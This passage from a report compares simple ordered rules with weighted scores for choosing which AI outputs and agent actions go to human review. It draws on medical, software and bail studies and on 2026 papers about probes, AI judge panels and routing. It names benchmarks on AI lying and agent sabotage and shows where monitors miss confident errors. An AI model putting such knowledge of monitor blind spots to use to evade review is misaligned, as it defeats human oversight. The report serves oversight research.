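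| 500 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

With 500 labels the false assumption gives better weights, and with 5,000 it gives much worse ones.

Separate weights always fit the labelled sample at least as well as a shared weight, because the fitting procedure can make them equal. But they are more prone to overfitting. In about one in six samples of 1,000, cue C looks stronger than cue B, and separate weights would then rank new cases in the wrong order, a mistake that a shared weight avoids.

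Both of these options add up cues. An ordered rule simplifies in a different way, because it needs only the order of the cues and, for a tree, the exits. Critics object that finding the order also takes a lot of work. Katsikopoulos (2010) cites a calculation that ordering nine cues for comparing 83 German cities takes 30,627 comparisons, one for each cue and each pair of cities. The reply is that people can borrow an order from others' experience. A company could likewise take its order from another team's incident reports, but it could borrow weights too, so this reply supports scores as much as trees.

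### Contests on medical data

In 2017, Woike and colleagues compared prediction methods on 11 medical datasets, each with 62 to 768 cases and 5 to 22 cues. They fitted each method to 15%, 50% or 85% of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 2,500 times.

One method tested, profile memorisation, records how often patients with each combination of cues had the disease. No other rule that uses the same cues can outperform it on the cases used to build it. But it needs a separate estimate for every combination, and 22 yes-or-no cues allow more than four million. Another method, naive Bayes, treats the cues as independent within each class and adds up their weights, as the company's score does. The others were fast-and-frugal trees built in nine different ways.

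Naive Bayes was the most accurate method at every sample size. It correctly classified about five percentage points more of the new cases than memorisation did. Most trees also beat memorisation when Woike and colleagues compared hit rates and false-alarm rates. Using half of the cases for fitting, they obtained 99 results for trees, one for each building method on each dataset. Of these, 74 were better than memorisation could achieve at any threshold, 19 were level with it and six were worse.

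The trees roughly matched naive Bayes on nine of the 11 datasets, but on two of those nine no method did better than chance, so a tie there means little. On the other two datasets, which appear to be the ones with the most cues (13 and 22), most trees did clearly worse than naive Bayes. The comparison is good evidence for simple methods in general, but the best-performing method was a weighted score.

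*Comparing Fast and Frugal Trees and Bayesian Networks for Risk Assessment* (Laskey and Martignon, 2014) reports a similar comparison on 11 medical datasets, with training samples of 9 to 691 cases. The comparison included logistic regression and CART, a standard method for building decision trees without the fast-and-frugal restrictions. Naive Bayes again did slightly better than the other methods. According to Woike and colleagues, who used the same datasets, one of the fast-and-frugal trees beat both regression and CART when the training samples were smallest.

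These two comparisons are not independent, because they share data and an author. The 2014 paper also takes its tree and regression results from an earlier chapter by Martignon, Katsikopoulos and Woike. The same three published a study of trees in 2008, and Phillips and colleagues cite Martignon and colleagues as evidence that trees predict about as well as logistic regression.

### Trees against machine learning

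In 2017, Phillips and colleagues sought a comparison with stronger methods. They tested trees built by their ifan method against six other methods on 10 datasets, which had 68 to 17,895 cases and 6 to 280 cues. The six included regularised logistic regression, which pulls the weights towards zero, adding some bias to reduce variance. They also included the support-vector machine, which separates two classes using the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.

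The researchers fitted every method to half the cases and tested it on the other half, 100 times for each dataset. The table gives the average balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. The support-vector machine crashed on two datasets, so the last column averages the published figures for the other eight.

| Method | All 10 datasets | The 8 that every method completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-and-frugal tree | 0.83 | 0.85 |
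| CART | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Support-vector machine | – | 0.86 |

The trees performed about one point worse than the best methods, although they used fewer than two cues per case on average and left 87% of the available information unused.

Results for single datasets show that performance depends heavily on the amount of data. The smallest dataset describes 68 heart patients with 280 cues. With only 34 patients to learn from, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.52, barely better than chance, while the tree scored 0.66, regularised regression 0.70 and naive Bayes 0.71. Ordinary regression failed because it had far too many weights to estimate and no regularisation to limit them, not because it adds up cues, since regularised regression and naive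 Bayes do that too. On the largest dataset, the tree scored 0.96 and most of the other methods 0.99, so the tree's average error rate was about four times theirs.

The accuracy of a simple tree depends on how it is built. In a separate comparison of building methods on the same datasets, ifan and dfan both averaged 0.81. The older pencil-and-paper methods did worse, with zig-zag averaging 0.75 and max 0.64.

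### Finding software defects

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, tried trees on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs, a task that resembles reviewing AI outputs. For 10 Java projects, they fitted each method to older versions (244 to 2,411 cases) and tested it on the latest one. This is a more realistic test than a random split because, in real use, methods fitted to past cases have to predict later ones.

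Each tree used up to four cues, and Chen and colleagues kept whichever of the 16 exit patterns did best on the older versions. The opponents were logistic regression, naive Bayes, a support-vector machine and a clustering method. One measure was the distance from a perfect result:

distance = √(((1 − hit rate)² + (false-alarm rate)²) / 2)

The other measure was how quickly people would find the bugs by reading the code in the order the method suggested. The trees did better on both measures, with very few exceptions. Their results also changed little when Chen and colleagues removed three quarters of the cues, while the results of some other methods changed a lot.

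Chen and colleagues then predicted how long reported issues would stay open in eight other projects. Trees did better in 43 of 56 tests against other methods, including random forests.

The best-performing trees often resembled the company's. The most common exit pattern, chosen in 14 of 40 defect tests, flags a piece of code if it shows one strong warning sign, checked first, or if none of the three weaker checks that follow clears it.

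### Cutoffs and tuning

These comparisons may overstate how well trees perform. A tree's exits determine how readily it flags a case, and both Phillips and colleagues and Chen and colleagues chose the exits to do well on the measure they later used in the test. Phillips and colleagues ran the competing models on default settings, which normally classify a case as positive only if its estimated probability is above 50%.

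The company's own figures show how much a cutoff can matter. Its tree and its score rank the same 312 actions highest, but with a cutoff of 50%, the score would escalate only 101 actions and catch 84 of the 200 harmful ones. The score's balanced accuracy would be 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the tree. With a cutoff of 10%, the two rules would make identical decisions.

This could explain part of the trees' success. They beat every competing method on two of the 10 datasets. In those two, 16% and 35% of cases were positive, so a 50% cutoff may have been too strict. On the two most evenly split datasets, credit and heart disease, the best competing method beat the tree by two and four points respectively.

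Some of the evidence for trees doesn't depend on choosing a single cutoff. Woike and colleagues compared the methods at every cutoff, and most trees still kept up with naive Bayes. Chen and colleagues measured reading order, which doesn't require a cutoff, although they had selected the trees to do well on that measure.

Percentage correct, the main measure in the 2014 contest, is a poor guide when harm is rare. If the company released all 10,000 actions unread, it would be right about 98.0% of the time. Its tree would catch 136 harmful actions but raise 176 false alarms, so it would be right 97.6% of the time. In the 11 medical datasets, between 26% and 84% of cases were positive, so this problem was much milder.

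The methods compared with the simple rules could also have been stronger. Chen and colleagues drew the four methods for their defect tests at random from groups that an earlier study had ranked by performance, so two came from the weaker half. None of these comparisons included gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and which are often among the best methods for data in tables. A small team that would use the default settings anyway can still learn something when a simple rule outperforms methods run that way.

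### A short weighted checklist

In a 2017 study of 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences, Jung and colleagues compared rules at every cutoff to avoid the problem of relying on a single one. Their bail score adds points for youth and for missed court dates. At every release rate, it did almost exactly as well as a random forest that used 64 features.

If judges had released everyone with fewer than 10.5 points, they would have released 84% of defendants instead of 69%, and the share who missed a court date would have risen only from 13.3% to 13.6%. Jung and colleagues estimated these figures with a statistical model, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They then tested how the result would change if judges had noticed something that the records left out. A hidden trait that doubled the odds of release, and doubled or halved the odds of missing court, typically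 changed the result by only half a percentage point.

Choosing the cues took some knowledge of the courts, so Jung and colleagues also devised a general method, select-regress-and-round:

1. Select up to k cues, adding at each step the one that most improves the prediction.
2. Fit a regularised logistic regression to those cues alone.
3. Divide every weight by the largest one, multiply by a whole number M, and round.

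Across 22 public datasets with 11 to 93 features each, checklists with at most five features and weights from −3 to 3 had an average AUROC of 0.87. Logistic regression with all the features did about as well, but random forests reached 0.92. This means the checklists ranked 13% of pairs of one positive and one negative case in the wrong order, compared with 8% for random forests, a difference that could matter in a large queue.

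Rounding alone lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A slower method that searches directly for the best whole-number weights averaged 86% accuracy, the same as the checklists, even with up to six hours of computing for each model.

Jung and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why crude weights work. It treats simplification as random noise added to a better score. If that score follows a normal curve in each class, with the same spread in both, then

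AUROC of simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC of better score) / √(1 + γ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the better score within each class. In the 22 datasets, γ averaged 0.22 for the five-feature checklists, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.88. If γ were 0.5, the AUROC would fall to 0.85.

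Jung and colleagues call their rules fast and frugal, but their study isn't direct support for trees because select-regress-and-round produces a small weighted score. A score is non-compensatory if each cue outweighs all the lower cues combined. With whole-number weights, this requires at least 4, 2 and 1 for three yes-or-no cues, and at least 16 for the first of five. In a checklist with three or more separate cues and a maximum weight of 3, the lower cues can therefore always match or outweigh at least one cue above them. Jung and colleagues didn't test an ordered rule, so their results support simplicity but don't show whether one strong cue should settle the decision.

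### How the winner changes with sample size

Most of the datasets in these comparisons are small. Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, studied the effect of dataset size by drawing learning curves, which plot a method's performance on new cases against the number of cases used to fit it. Their 36 datasets ranged from about 700 to more than a million cases.

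The trees in this comparison came from C4.5, a program that can grow very large trees, so regression was the simpler method and the tree the more flexible one. A fast-and-frugal tree, by contrast, is simpler than regression. The results are therefore evidence about how much data a flexible method needs, and they don't show that a three-cue tree needs more labels than a score.

Regression generally did better with few training cases, and C4.5 decision trees did better with many. The same method led at every training size in only 14 of the 36 datasets. On the largest dataset, which covered patents, the tree overtook regression only after more than 100,000 cases. On census data, the tree overtook regression in accuracy at around 10,000 cases but still ranked cases less well at almost 40,000. A review queue depends on ranking, so a company may need more labelled cases than a comparison of accuracy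 would suggest.

Comparing the tree with regression at only one sample size can therefore mislead. Perlich and colleagues used 36 datasets, and by choosing the sample size for each that most favoured the tree, they could show it winning on accuracy in 22, tying in 13 and losing in one. With sizes that favoured regression, the tree won in eight, tied in 14 and lost in 14.

Which method predicted better also depended on how hard the classes were to separate. When the best method could reach an AUROC above 0.8, the tree usually ended up predicting better than regression. When the classes overlapped too much for any method to reach that level, regression usually predicted better, because the tree fitted noise in the data.

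Perlich and colleagues also describe an experiment by Domingos and Pazzani, who generated artificial data that a rule-learning program could in principle describe perfectly. Naive Bayes still predicted better on small samples, although its assumptions didn't fit the data. The rule-learning program had no bias, but its variance was too high with so few cases.

The simplest scores seem to do best when there are very few training cases. In *Learning from Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) compared simple rules on 63 datasets and found that a few training cases were enough for substantial progress, and that tallying did clearly better than the alternatives when cases were fewest. Tallying is compensatory, meaning that several cues together can outweigh a strong one, so a shortage of labels is not a reason to rely on one strong cue.

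Because harm is rare, a company can have a huge number of outputs and still be near the left end of the curve. Even 10,000 labelled actions, far more than any of the medical datasets contained, would include only about 200 harmful ones.

Perlich and colleagues combined a tree with logistic regression on Californian housing data, giving the tree the regression's predicted probability as an extra cue. This hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods at each sample size, and clearly beat both near the sample size where they performed equally well.

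### Heuristics as extreme priors

The company could also compromise by estimating separate weights for cues B and C, then moving each one halfway towards their average. The squared error would be about 0.30 with 500 labels and 0.16 with 1,000, lower in both cases than with separate weights or a shared one. With 5,000 labels it would be 0.05, slightly higher than with separate weights.

Bayesian statistics describes this kind of compromise with a prior, which is the builder's belief about the weights before seeing any data. A builder who is certain that B and C are equally strong will use a shared weight whatever the sample contains, while one with no prior belief will use the separate estimates. Anyone in between starts from equal weights and moves away from them as evidence accumulates. In this example, the best compromise keeps about a third of the estimated difference between the two weights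 with 500 labels, half with 1,000 and more than four fifths with 5,000.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that regression with a prior turns into tallying or take-the-best as certain priors become infinitely strong, and is ordinary regression when the prior has no strength. In their simulations, priors of intermediate strength predicted best. They conclude that ignoring information is never the best policy in itself, and that simple rules do well when their built-in assumptions are close to the truth. This conclusion doesn't account for the effort of collecting cues or explaining a rule, which can still favour a simpler one.

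Woike and colleagues describe a 2015 simulation that fits this explanation. In it, Woike, Hoffrage and Petty modelled investors who judged business plans using equal weights, a fast-and-frugal tree, logistic regression or CART. When all the cues were equally good, as equal weighting assumes, equal weights did best and the tree did very badly. The tree beat all the other methods when each cue was much weaker than the one before it, which is the pattern the tree assumes.

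*Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019) recasts take-the-best, an ordered rule, as a probability model that learns from training data. The model can also use prior information and learn how far apart two options must be on a numerical cue before that cue decides between them.

A company can choose the strength of its prior by testing several settings on labelled cases left out of the fitting, as Jung and colleagues did for their regularised regressions. But if it divides a sample of 1,000 actions into five parts, each part will have only about four harmful actions. That is too few to distinguish a good setting from a lucky one, so at that stage the company would have to use its judgment.

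## What tests on AI outputs have found

The comparisons described so far used medical records, software bugs and court cases. Six papers from 2026 test review rules, or similar methods, on AI outputs. They test an ordered rule, single cues, several combined scores and a list of fixed patterns. None fits both a fast-and-frugal tree and a weighted score to the same cues and compares the two, so the papers can't directly show which approach works better.

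### Conflicting criteria as a cue

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing simple rules with weighted scores on the same cues. It uses the HUMAINE dataset, in which people compared two AI systems on four criteria: task performance, communication style, smoothness of the interaction, and trust and safety. On each criterion, a person could favour either system or rate them equal. The dataset also records which system won overall.

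An automatic rule picks the system that wins on more criteria. It reaches a verdict in 26,710 of 30,425 comparisons. In 487 of those verdicts, or 1.8%, it picks the system that lost overall, which is close to the invented company's 2% error rate. Pan and colleagues asked which verdicts a reviewer should check.

One rule sends a verdict to human review if two criteria favour one system, one favours the other and the fourth is tied. People may weight the criteria differently, and some weightings would turn this split into a draw. If each criterion can have 20% to 40% of the weight, two criteria against one may have only 40% on each side, whereas three against one always win because they have at least 60%. The rule needs no labelled cases. It flags 2,222 verdicts (8.32%), which contain 263 of the 487 errors.

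The table compares this conflict rule with three other ways of using the same four criteria. A tally puts the narrowest wins first in line for review. An ordered rule puts every comparison with any conflict among the criteria ahead of the rest, then sorts each group by margin. A logistic regression, fitted to 18,674 earlier verdicts, estimates the risk of error from the criteria and their combinations. The last two columns also count a verdict as wrong if the person judged the comparison an overall tie.

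| Ranking | 1% budget | 5% | 8.32% | 20% | 8.32%, ties count | 20%, ties count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict rule | 6% | 32% | 54% | 60% | 24% | 33% |
| Conflicts first, then narrowest win | 6% | 32% | 54% | 74% | 24% | 51% |
| Tally (narrowest win first) | 3% | 16% | 27% | 64% | 23% | 56% |
| Learned risk (logistic regression) | 13% | 43% | 54% | 76% | 32% | 61% |

The conflict rule matches the regression at only one of the seven review budgets tested, 8.32%. At smaller budgets, the conflict rule selects at random from its 2,222 cases, while the regression can rank the riskier conflicts above the milder ones. At larger budgets, the conflict rule runs out of cases and fills the remaining places at random. The ordered rule avoids this second problem, and at a 20% budget it comes within about two points of the regression without using any labels.

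The tally does badly because a system gets the same one-criterion lead whether it wins on one criterion and draws on the other three, or wins on two and loses on one. The published counts imply that the verdict was wrong in about 3% of comparisons with one win and no losses, and in about 12% of those with two wins and one loss.

Counting ties brings the number of errors to 2,035, because people often called the result a tie when only one criterion separated the systems. Narrow wins with and without a conflict are now both wrong a little over a fifth of the time, so a conflict no longer signals extra risk. The conflict rule catches no more errors than the tally does at 8.32%, and the learned ranking leads at every budget. An ordered rule can therefore match a fitted score when the right cue comes first, but the right cue depends on what the organisation counts as an error. With thousands of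 labelled verdicts, the regression is the safer choice.

These cues were also unusually good because people scored the criteria, whereas a company would probably have a model score them. Another test by Pan and colleagues suggests how much the source of the scores matters. It used a dataset called MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of responses. The researchers named a winner only if one response was at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. Over the same 2,707 comparisons, this verdict contradicted a person's overall preference 16 times (0.6%) when it was based on that person's own criterion scores and 780 times (29%) when it was based on the average of the other three people's scores.

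### One strong cue or several weaker ones

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three small language models answer about 6,100 questions on companies' financial filings. Each answer is a number, such as a growth rate, so software can mark it. Wang then tested several ways of choosing which answers a person should review.

Four of the cues come from the model's output. Three measure the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote, and the fourth, a self-check, is the model's assessment of whether its own answer is true. Wang trained a combination of these four on labelled answers, trying gradient-boosted trees and two kinds of logistic regression and keeping whichever did best. Wang compared this combination with a single cue, a probe, which estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct.

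Another rule, which has two stages, assigns part of the review budget to the answers that rank worst on the combined output cues and the rest to those that rank worst on the probe. A good result on one measure can't remove an answer queued because of the other, so the rule is non-compensatory between the two measures.

The table shows the share of wrong answers that each rule caught when 20% of answers were sent to human review. The last column shows the largest share that any ranking could catch, calculated from each model's error rate.

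| Model | Answers wrong | Self-check | Four output cues combined | Probe | Two-stage | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 37% | 38% | 45% | 45% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 32% | 38% | 44% | 45% | 63% |

With a 20% budget, choosing at random would catch 20%. The probe beat the combination by six or seven points for Qwen and Gemma, a gap chance would not easily explain. For Llama, whose output cues were more informative, the two performed about the same. Results were similar with budgets of 10% and 30%. At 20%, the two-stage rule added less than two points to the probe's result, and none of those gains was statistically clear. Its largest gain was 2.4 points, for Llama at 30%.

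Wang also combined all the cues into one score by adding the output cues to the probe, which usually helped a little. AUROC rose from 0.786 to 0.794 for Qwen, from 0.764 to 0.792 for Llama and from 0.776 to 0.796 for Gemma. On a second set of 1,138 questions, it rose by two points for Qwen and three for Llama, but fell by two for Gemma. Wang doesn't report how many errors the combined score would catch at a fixed budget, which a review team would want to know.

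This result is good evidence that a better source of information helps more than a better way of combining weak ones. It doesn't clearly favour a single cue over a weighted score, because the probe is itself a logistic regression on about 4,000 internal measurements, a far larger weighted sum than the one it beat. Training it also took thousands of labelled answers. Nor does the result show that a strong cue should decide the outcome regardless of the others, since the score that let other cues offset the probe did slightly better in five of the six comparisons.

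The probe's AUROC is also less impressive than it looks, because a fair baseline is about 0.63, not 0.5. Wang trained the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Qwen with random weights, and it still reached 0.625. Surface features of the text evidently carry some information about which answers are wrong.

In content moderation, Bachar and colleagues found what looks like the opposite: a weighted score usually beat single cues. The single cues were the probability the language model gave its chosen label, that label's lead over the runner-up, and how evenly the model spread probability over the possible labels. The weighted score combined all three with the model's stated confidence and whether it had called the evidence or the moderation policy inconclusive.

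On English texts, the score had a higher AUROC than the best single cue for all seven language models. The gain ranged from almost nothing for GPT-4o to ten points for GPT-4o mini. On short videos, the score had a higher AUROC for only three of nine models. For most of the other six, it was lower by less than a point, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the best single cue.

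One possible reason is the number of labelled cases. The score for texts was trained on about 3,500 and the score for videos on about 800, which probably included only 100 to 250 errors. This would fit the earlier finding that fitted weights need plenty of data. But the videos were also harder, with 12 languages and several kinds of input, and each video test contained only 45 errors, so small differences could be due to chance.

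Bachar and colleagues also compared the total cost of reviews and missed errors under each rule, with no fixed review budget. For GPT-4o mini on texts, the best single cue escalated 331 of about 900 labels and cost $132, while the weighted score escalated 148 and cost $38. The score was cheaper for all seven models on texts and for six of the nine on videos.

Those savings probably overstate the benefit of adding cues. For GPT-4o on texts, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.905 to 0.906, yet the cost fell from $74 to $51. Most of that drop probably comes from where the thresholds lie. The single-cue rules for GPT-4o mini cost more than the $127 of escalating nothing, which a well-chosen threshold should avoid. On videos, the weighted score also cost more than escalating nothing for two models, at $45 and $47 against $42.

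The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bachar and colleagues' three single cues all come from the same set of probabilities, and their AUROCs differ by at most one point for any given model. The other cues in the weighted score added new information. When Bachar and colleagues removed one of them, the model's stated confidence, costs rose by roughly 5% to 15%. Wang's probe was also valuable because it used information that the output cues lacked.

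### Errors that look confident

Information beyond the usual cues matters most when an output shows no outward sign of trouble. To find such outputs, Wang asked each model the same question eight more times and called the original answer confident if all eight new answers agreed with it. By this test, 19% of all of Qwen's answers were confident and wrong, as were 14% of Gemma's and 5% of Llama's.

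Among confident answers, the combination of output cues was not much better than chance at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen and Gemma and 0.54 for Llama. The probe scored 0.77 for Qwen, 0.76 for Gemma and 0.70 for Llama. Its advantage was largest when the model had found the right figures but used the wrong operation or got the sign wrong. An answer can be fluent and still contain such an error, for example if the model calculates revenue growth by subtracting this year's revenue from last year's.

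When only 20% of answers could be reviewed, ranking all answers by the probe also caught more confident errors than the combination of output cues: 40% compared with 25% for Qwen, 33% with 22% for Gemma, and 26% with 11% for Llama. For Llama, the two-stage rule used four fifths of its reviews on answers that looked uncertain and caught only 16% of the confident errors. It still had the highest overall hit rate, so a company that looked only at that figure would miss how few confident errors the rule caught.

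When the eight repeats disagreed, the output cues were still useful, and on the smaller set of questions their combination outperformed the probe for all three models.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied a similar blind spot in panels of AI judges. In their tests, between 5 and 17 language models voted on which of two answers was better or correct, and the majority decided. A split vote is the obvious cue for human review, but models with similar training can agree for the same bad reason, and their agreement can make a wrong verdict look safe.

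Ba and colleagues use three signals instead. The first, u, is how undecided the panel is once a statistical model has allowed for each judge's habits. The second, c, is high when judges are unsure or when their confidence doesn't fit what the rest of the panel would predict. The third, s, is how much the verdict depends on incidental conditions, such as which answer the judges read first. Each signal becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, and the risk score is

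score = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

The formula uses no labels and counts the three signals equally, like Dawes's improper models, but it treats extreme values differently from an average. In one of the paper's examples, all the judges agreed, u was 0.65 and c was 0.48, but s was higher than in almost all of the roughly 5,200 reference cases. The average of the three signals would be 0.71, while the formula gives 0.97. Another case had moderately high signals of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, which give 0.79 by either method. The formula therefore ranks the first case above the second, the reverse of the order an average would give.

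The score is therefore compensatory in form, but it works almost like a trigger at the top of the scale. If s is as extreme as in the first example, the score can't fall below about 0.94, even if the other two signals are zero. This may suit an organisation that wants one very unusual cue to be enough for escalation without a separate rule.

Ba and colleagues compared their score with four existing measures of uncertainty, including how evenly the votes split. The table shows the best of the four in each case. The researchers report the error rate among the half of verdicts that looked safest. The last two columns show the share of errors that reviewers would catch by reading the other half, calculated from that rate.

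| Benchmark | Verdicts wrong | AUROC, best existing measure | AUROC, three-signal score | Errors caught, best existing measure | Errors caught, three-signal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (preferences) | 34% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 68% | 72% |
| HaluEval (false statements) | 19% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 79% | 80% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 83% | 86% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 64% | 68% |
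| LLMEval² (preferences) | 21% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 60% | 62% |

The score ranked first every time, but by a small margin. The last two benchmarks had only 83 and 40 test cases, so their differences could easily be due to chance. HaluEval and MMLU had no reordered or reworded versions of the questions, so only the signals u and c were available, and the AUROC rose by less than 0.01. In Chatbot Arena, where all three signals were available, it rose by 0.02.

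The advantage was larger when Ba and colleagues compared only verdicts with identical votes from each judge, where the vote itself couldn't help. Their score then had an average AUROC of 0.69, against 0.62 for the best other measure. This modestly supports combining signals without fitted weights. But they don't report how well u, c or s performs alone, so the gain may come from one good new signal rather than the combination. A review budget of half of all outputs is also far more than most teams could manage.

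### Cues borrowed from another task

A cue that works well on one task may be weak on another. When Wang trained the probe on one set of financial questions and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output cues it was meant to replace. This happened even though both sets consist of numerical questions about company reports. An organisation using the probe would need labelled answers for each task and would have to run the model itself, because the probe requires access to the model's internals.

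*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a written list of warning patterns, which might seem easier to carry over because it relies on experience instead of fitted numbers. In the paper's task, which differs a little from review, a router chooses between an AI system's answer and the majority answer of three people. The router gains when it picks the people's answer on questions that the AI gets wrong.

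The router with the list is a language model that reads only the question. By default it chooses the AI. It chooses people if the question clearly matches any one of five patterns:

- facts about named people or things that anyone could look up
- manipulation in a conversation
- familiar kinds of fraud
- slow step-by-step procedures, such as counting letters
- judgments that rest on shared culture

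The patterns came from an earlier study of where people outperform AI systems. Under the instructions, a clear match with any pattern overrides the model's general preference for the AI, so the rule is non-compensatory and each pattern works as a fixed trigger.

Shi and colleagues also tested routers based on confidence. One uses a single cue and picks the people whenever the AI's confidence is below a threshold. Another is compensatory and uses logistic regressions to weigh the AI's confidence against the people's. Both measure the AI's confidence by how much its repeated answers agree with each other, and the people's by how much the three people agree. The table shows how each router changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with always using the AI's answer.

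| Dataset | Pattern list | Pattern list with worked examples | AI confidence threshold | Both confidences weighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench (cultural knowledge) | −6.9 | −6.8 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| FACTS (factual questions) | −4.2 | −4.2 | +3.8 | +5.0 |
| Attune (emotional understanding) | +4.1 | +4.7 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Liar's Bench (lies by AI models) | +4.6 | +5.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| SafeAgent (unsafe plans by AI agents) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
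| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by AI agents) | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| BBEH-Safety (reasoning) | −1.3 | 0.0 | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| Diff-Aware (bias and fairness) | −6.9 | −10.3 | −3.4 | −5.2 |

The pattern list worked with GPT-5.4-mini and the confidence routers with Claude Sonnet, so numbers can be compared fairly within each half of the table but not directly between the halves.

On average, the pattern list scored about one point lower than always using the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It scored about 15 points below a perfect router, which would be right whenever either source was. Its gain on Liar's Bench and loss on CulturalBench are both statistically significant, but with several comparisons on each of eight datasets, one or two such results could arise by chance.

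The CulturalBench results suggest what went wrong. At least two of the five patterns fit questions about culture, so the list favours sending those questions to people. The router's accuracy was within a point of people's accuracy, as it would be if it had sent people nearly every question, but the AI was about seven points more accurate than people. On FACTS, too, the router did almost exactly as well as people alone. The list seems to have divided whole subjects between people and the AI more than individual questions, and it gave some subjects to the less accurate of the two.

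This is evidence against borrowing a list of triggers from another setting. It is much weaker evidence about a list that an organisation draws up from errors in its own queue, because Shi and colleagues didn't test that kind of list.

In the confidence columns, adding a second cue barely improved accuracy. Over all 3,163 test questions, Sonnet alone was right 67.0% of the time. The threshold on its confidence raised this to 67.8%, and also weighing the people's confidence raised it to 68.0%. With Google's Gemini as the AI, neither router improved accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The second cue may have added little because it was weak. Agreement among the three people had an AUROC of only 0.64 for whether their answer was right.

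A perfect router would have reached 79% with Sonnet, so all of these rules missed most of the possible gain. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even when they picked the router that did best on the test questions for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. When cues are this uninformative, choosing a compensatory rule over a non-compensatory one makes little difference.

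### When a language model applies the rule

The pattern list raises a practical problem because a language model had to follow a rule written in English. Pan and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They gave six models the exact results of comparisons on five criteria and told them to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise to leave the case undecided. The instructions banned weighting the criteria or going by the majority.

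All six models were told to apply a non-compensatory rule, and they handled the easy cases perfectly. But when the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two responses to see which choices didn't depend on which came first. In 577 cases a model chose the same response both times, and that response always met the majority of the criteria, which showed that the models had counted cues instead of applying the rule.

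Letting models reason before answering almost removed the problem. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. A few lines of code would apply the rule without errors, so an organisation has little reason to use a model for this step.

Having a model decide in steps may not make much difference either. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested choosing which of 73 policies applied to a case. A model working down a tree was right 93.1% of the time, and one choosing from the whole list at once was right 92.4% of the time. The difference could be due to chance.

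But code can't fix the cues themselves. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of responses for which four people had agreed that the criteria conflicted, and gave models each pair in both orders, with the same strict rule. This time the models had to read the responses and score the criteria themselves. The strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol, reported a conflict in 29 of its 45 valid answers. In the other 16, its scores made one response better on some criteria and worse on none, so it correctly followed the rule and named a winner. A queue that relied on those scores to detect conflicts would have released all 16 without review.

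## What limited reviewer time changes

The company's tree leaves part of the review budget unused, and no other exit pattern comes closer to filling it. A weighted score with many distinct values can fit a budget more closely, because reviewers can start with the highest-scoring actions and stop when their time runs out. If the second model rated each action from 0 to 100 instead of only objecting or not, its ratings and the two yes-or-no cues could produce up to 404 different totals, and few actions would tie at the point where reviewers stop.

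The score loses most of this advantage when every cue is a yes or a no. The company's score has only eight values, so reviewers spend their last 188 reads on a random selection of the outputs that show only cue B (the second model's objection).

A tree can fill the available reviewer time in the same way if the company ranks the tree's exits by how often the actions at each exit are harmful.

| Exit | Actions | Harmful | Chance of harm |
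|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 218 | 120 | 55% |
| Reversible, flagged, personal data | 94 | 16 | 17% |
| Reversible, flagged, no personal data | 723 | 24 | 3.3% |
| Reversible, not flagged | 8,966 | 40 | 0.4% |

Reviewers read everything from the first two exits and a random sample of 188 actions from the third. They catch 142 harmful actions, the same number as with the score. The random sample also lets the company estimate how much harm the third exit contains.

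The tree ranks all actions in the same exit equally, which still matters when reviewers can read a different number of actions. The first exit mixes actions that have a 97% chance of harm with others that have a 31% chance. If reviewers can read only 150 actions, choosing at random from that exit would catch about 83 harmful ones, while choosing by score would catch 99. Sorting the actions in each exit by the remaining cues closes that gap. If the tree has a numerical cue, another option is to move its cutoff until the queue is the right length.

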